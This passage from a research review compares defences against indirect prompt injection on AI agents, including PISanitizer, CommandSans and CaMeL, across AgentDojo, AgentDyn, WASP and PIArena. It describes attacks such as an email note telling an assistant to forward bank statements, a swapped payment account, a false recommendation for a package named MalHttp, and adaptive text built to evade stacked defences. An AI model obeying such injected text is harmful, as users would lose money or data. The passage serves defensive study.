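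PISanitizer kept about 77% of the undefended agent's utility, so it must have left in some helpful instructions, unless GPT-4o could often work out the missing step. A mild request to log in may attract less attention than an injected command.

Task length probably matters too. An AgentDyn task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and PISanitizer can delete something essential at any step. If the chance were 4% per step, an agent would keep 87% of its utility over 3.5 steps and 75% over 7.1. PISanitizer kept 87% on AgentDojo without an attack, so this rough calculation fits both benchmarks, although the AgentDyn figure includes attacks.

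PISanitizer made almost no difference on WASP. Geng and colleagues used 84 test cases, so the changes in attack success rate (from 0.37 to 0.38) and utility each amount to one case. They tested each case on one saved page instead of a live website, and counted an attack as successful if the model's response started to follow the injection. They don't explain why PISanitizer failed. The injected text may have scored below the deletion threshold, or the page's own buttons and prompts may have used up the five passes. A log of the deleted text would show which of these happened.

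Meta-SecAlign's low utility on the first two benchmarks is partly due to its underlying model, since the other defences in those tests protected GPT-4o.

### Separating helpful instructions from harmful ones

Das and colleagues' sanitizer, CommandSans, deletes only instructions addressed to an AI system. One of its training examples is an email that asks John to post his application and make a payment. The email also contains a note telling an email assistant to forward bank statements to an outside address. Only the note has the label "instruction", so the payment request would stay.

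Das and colleagues trained a small model of 279 million parameters to label each token this way. The model can't follow instructions, which makes it harder for injected text to hijack. The basic version was trained on 4,000 ordinary samples that GPT-4 had annotated, with no examples of attacks. A second version also trained on 5,431 synthetic tool results containing injections.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the second version reduced the ASR from 35% to 3%. Utility rose from 47% to 64% under attack and from 69% to 77% without an attack. Deleting text is unlikely to help an agent on clean tasks, so some of the increase without an attack may be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, utility without an attack fell from 89% to 85%. These results suggest that CommandSans deletes less of what agents need than PISanitizer does, but the two papers' baselines differ and neither paper compares the methods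 directly.

Its rule also has weaknesses. "Please log in first" is meant for whoever is using the page, which may be a person or an agent. An attacker could also address a fraudulent payment request to a human reader, and an agent that handles the user's bills might carry it out. *PARSE* (2026), which concerns documents in professional fields, suggests that this kind of labelling could mistake the legal "shall" or the phrase "management directs" for an injected instruction, but gives no test results for this hypothesis. *PARSE* also notes that nobody appears to have tested the method on attacks written to resemble ordinary professional text.

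Another option is to tell the sanitizer what the user wants. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "tool-output firewall", a language model that reads the user's task and a tool result, then removes any injection that asks for something unrelated to the task. If the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, the firewall could keep the payment request because it is related to the task, but it could keep a request with the attacker's account number for the same reason. The defender also has to sanitize a document again for each new task, which PISanitizer doesn't require.

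### Data that outlasts the instruction

An attacker may inject an instruction together with data, such as a request to judge the sentiment of a film review and the review to be judged. PISanitizer may then delete the request but leave some of the review. If the user asked whether a text message was spam, the backend model has to judge the message with part of a film review attached.

Deleting harmless text along with the injection doesn't raise the attack success rate (ASR), because the attacker's task still fails. The error shows up as lower utility on attacked inputs than on clean ones, such as 0.67 on attacked inputs and 0.76 on clean inputs in Open-Prompt-Injection, the benchmark that introduced the combined attack.

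Injected data left behind after sanitization does less damage in long documents, where a few stray sentences about a film are easy to ignore among thousands of words on another subject. When Geng and colleagues injected the same kinds of task into HotpotQA contexts, utility after sanitization was 0.59, as high as without an attack. On Qasper it was 0.30, compared with 0.32 without an attack.

Rennervate has the same problem. The judge preferred its sanitized texts to the clean originals almost half the time on familiar tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found much lower rates on some unfamiliar ones. When the user's task was grammar correction and the injected task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the judge preferred the sanitized text in only 2% to 17% of comparisons, depending on the model. The range was 8% to 30% when the user's task was sentiment analysis and the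 injected task was to compare two sentences.

Zhong and colleagues suspected that leftover data was lowering the win rates, so they repeated the test with injections that contained only an instruction. The win rates for both pairs of tasks rose by more than ten percentage points, but for grammar correction they were still around 20%, because a single wrongly deleted or retained token can spoil the corrected sentence.

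Comparing the texts themselves can hide this kind of damage. Zhong and colleagues also measured Jaccard similarity,

J = words found in both texts / words found in either text,

counting each distinct word once. It was mostly above 0.8, even on the tasks with low win rates. If a clean sentence has 20 different words and sanitization leaves three extra ones, the similarity is 20/23, or 0.87. A model asked to correct the grammar would still copy the three extra words into its answer.

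A defender could delete the sentences around a detected instruction as well, which would remove more of the injected data but also more of the real document. Zhong and colleagues let users decide whether a sanitized text is good enough. For work that depends on exact wording, such as grammar correction or contract review, rejecting the document and looking for a clean copy would be safer.

### False statements

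An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it an instruction. In an example from Geng and colleagues, a user asks which Python package to use for reading web pages, and the attacker has added a sentence calling a package named MalHttp the best choice. The model recommends MalHttp because it answers the user's question using this false information.

PISanitizer does little against this attack. In PIArena's test with false search results, it lowered the ASR only from 0.81 to 0.67. Utility was 0.48, compared with 0.43 with no defence and a clean level of 0.91. The small improvement may have come from passages containing a question or other wording that the sanitizing model responded to.

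Other defences did little better. The ASR was 0.58 with Meta-SecAlign, 0.78 with DataFilter and 0.82 with PromptArmor. Attention Tracker reduced it to 0.01, but its utility on clean inputs was zero.

A method that looks only for instructions can't solve this problem, because a true recommendation and a false one can have the same wording. If a document recommends the package MalHttp, a sanitizer that reads only the document has to treat it the same way whether the package is safe or steals passwords, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. More accurate attention scores wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart. A bill with a changed account number poses the same problem.

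Sanitization can make a false statement more convincing. If one page recommends MalHttp and another says "Do not install MalHttp", PISanitizer might delete the warning, because it is an instruction, and leave the recommendation.

Geng and colleagues suggest checking claims against trusted outside sources, but they didn't build or test this. Such a check would be practical where a reliable record exists, such as a company's list of approved packages or a supplier's known account number, but harder for questions whose only answers are on untrusted websites.

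The problem may also become more common. Geng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which the attacker persuades the victim with a plausible story.

### Asking a person or applying a policy

Geng and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid losing legitimate instructions but tested neither. In both, PISanitizer only finds the instructions, and a separate step determines what happens to them.

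One safeguard is to ask a person before a sensitive action such as a payment. The person may recognize the account or compare it with an earlier bill. The need for approval should depend on the action, whether or not PISanitizer found anything suspicious, since an injection it missed would otherwise lead to a payment without review. But frequent requests would train people to click "yes" without reading. Approval also doesn't protect against harmful answers and summaries, where the harm is in the text and there is no action to approve.

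The other proposal is to check flagged instructions against a security policy. For example, an agent might be allowed to pay only accounts that the user has paid before. This rule would allow a familiar supplier's bill but block an identically worded bill with a changed account number.

Researchers have tested security policies without a sanitizer. CaMeL, a leading example, turns the user's request into a program and controls where data from untrusted sources can go. Das and colleagues report that it securely completed 67% to 77% of tasks. On AgentDyn, however, no attacks succeeded but CaMeL also completed no tasks with any model, according to *AutoDojo* (2026). *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because each group of tasks would need extensive policies.

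Li and colleagues attribute the losses of CaMeL and similar systems to their reliance on an initial plan, which fails when the agent only learns later what it has to do. *PIPETTE* (2026) finds that CaMeL can block legitimate tool calls that depend on earlier results. A policy that applied only to the instructions PISanitizer flags might interfere less often, but it would not cover injections that PISanitizer missed.

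### Keeping a log

Keeping a log of deletions would add almost no overhead. It could record the deleted words, their position, their scores and the pass that removed them. If an agent then failed to pay a bill, its operator could see that the account details had been deleted. Geng and colleagues found the cause of the lost utility on AgentDojo by examining cases by hand, and a log would let an operator do the same in a live application. None of these papers tests whether logging improves results.

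The log doesn't show harmful text that PISanitizer missed, but a logged deletion can be a reason to look for it. If PISanitizer deletes an order to recommend a product, the document's other statements about that product are suspect. A cautious application could then set the whole document aside, but this would let an attacker block documents by planting obvious injections in them. Detectors have the same drawback, and sanitization was meant to avoid it.

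Rennervate can report an attack without deleting anything. A defender could run PISanitizer in a similar way for a trial period to learn which harmless instructions it would remove before any user depends on the result.

### Adding a model trained to resist injection

Geng and colleagues also suggest combining PISanitizer with Meta-SecAlign to stop weak injections that receive little attention but still influence the backend model. They didn't test the combination, but the results for each defense alone give some reason to expect it to work against fixed attacks. On WASP, where PISanitizer failed, Meta-SecAlign reduced the ASR to 0.06. Against GCG on PIArena's news summaries, the ASR was 0.86 with Meta-SecAlign and 0.11 with PISanitizer.

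Adaptive attacks are harder to predict. If the two defences failed independently at PIArena's rates of 86% and 21%, an attack would get past both about 18% of the time. But an attacker would look for text that defeats both, and the text most likely to survive sanitization might also be what the trained model follows most readily.

Meta-SecAlign's low utility would limit the combination, but other trained models lose less utility. *PIPETTE* trains an agent's model to inspect each tool result, ignore injected text and still use the rest. With Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo, utility without an attack was 92.8%, one task in 97 below the untrained model's 93.8%. Under adaptive attacks, utility with the same model fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

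If PISanitizer runs before a trained model, all its mistaken deletions remain, because the model can't use a payment instruction that has already been deleted. A defender could instead raise the deletion threshold, so that PISanitizer removes only the most forceful text and the trained model handles the rest. PISanitizer could also mark suspicious text instead of deleting it, leaving the trained model to use the user's request to determine whether to follow that text. Both arrangements would need testing on tasks like AgentDyn's, which a model can fail by ignoring every instruction.
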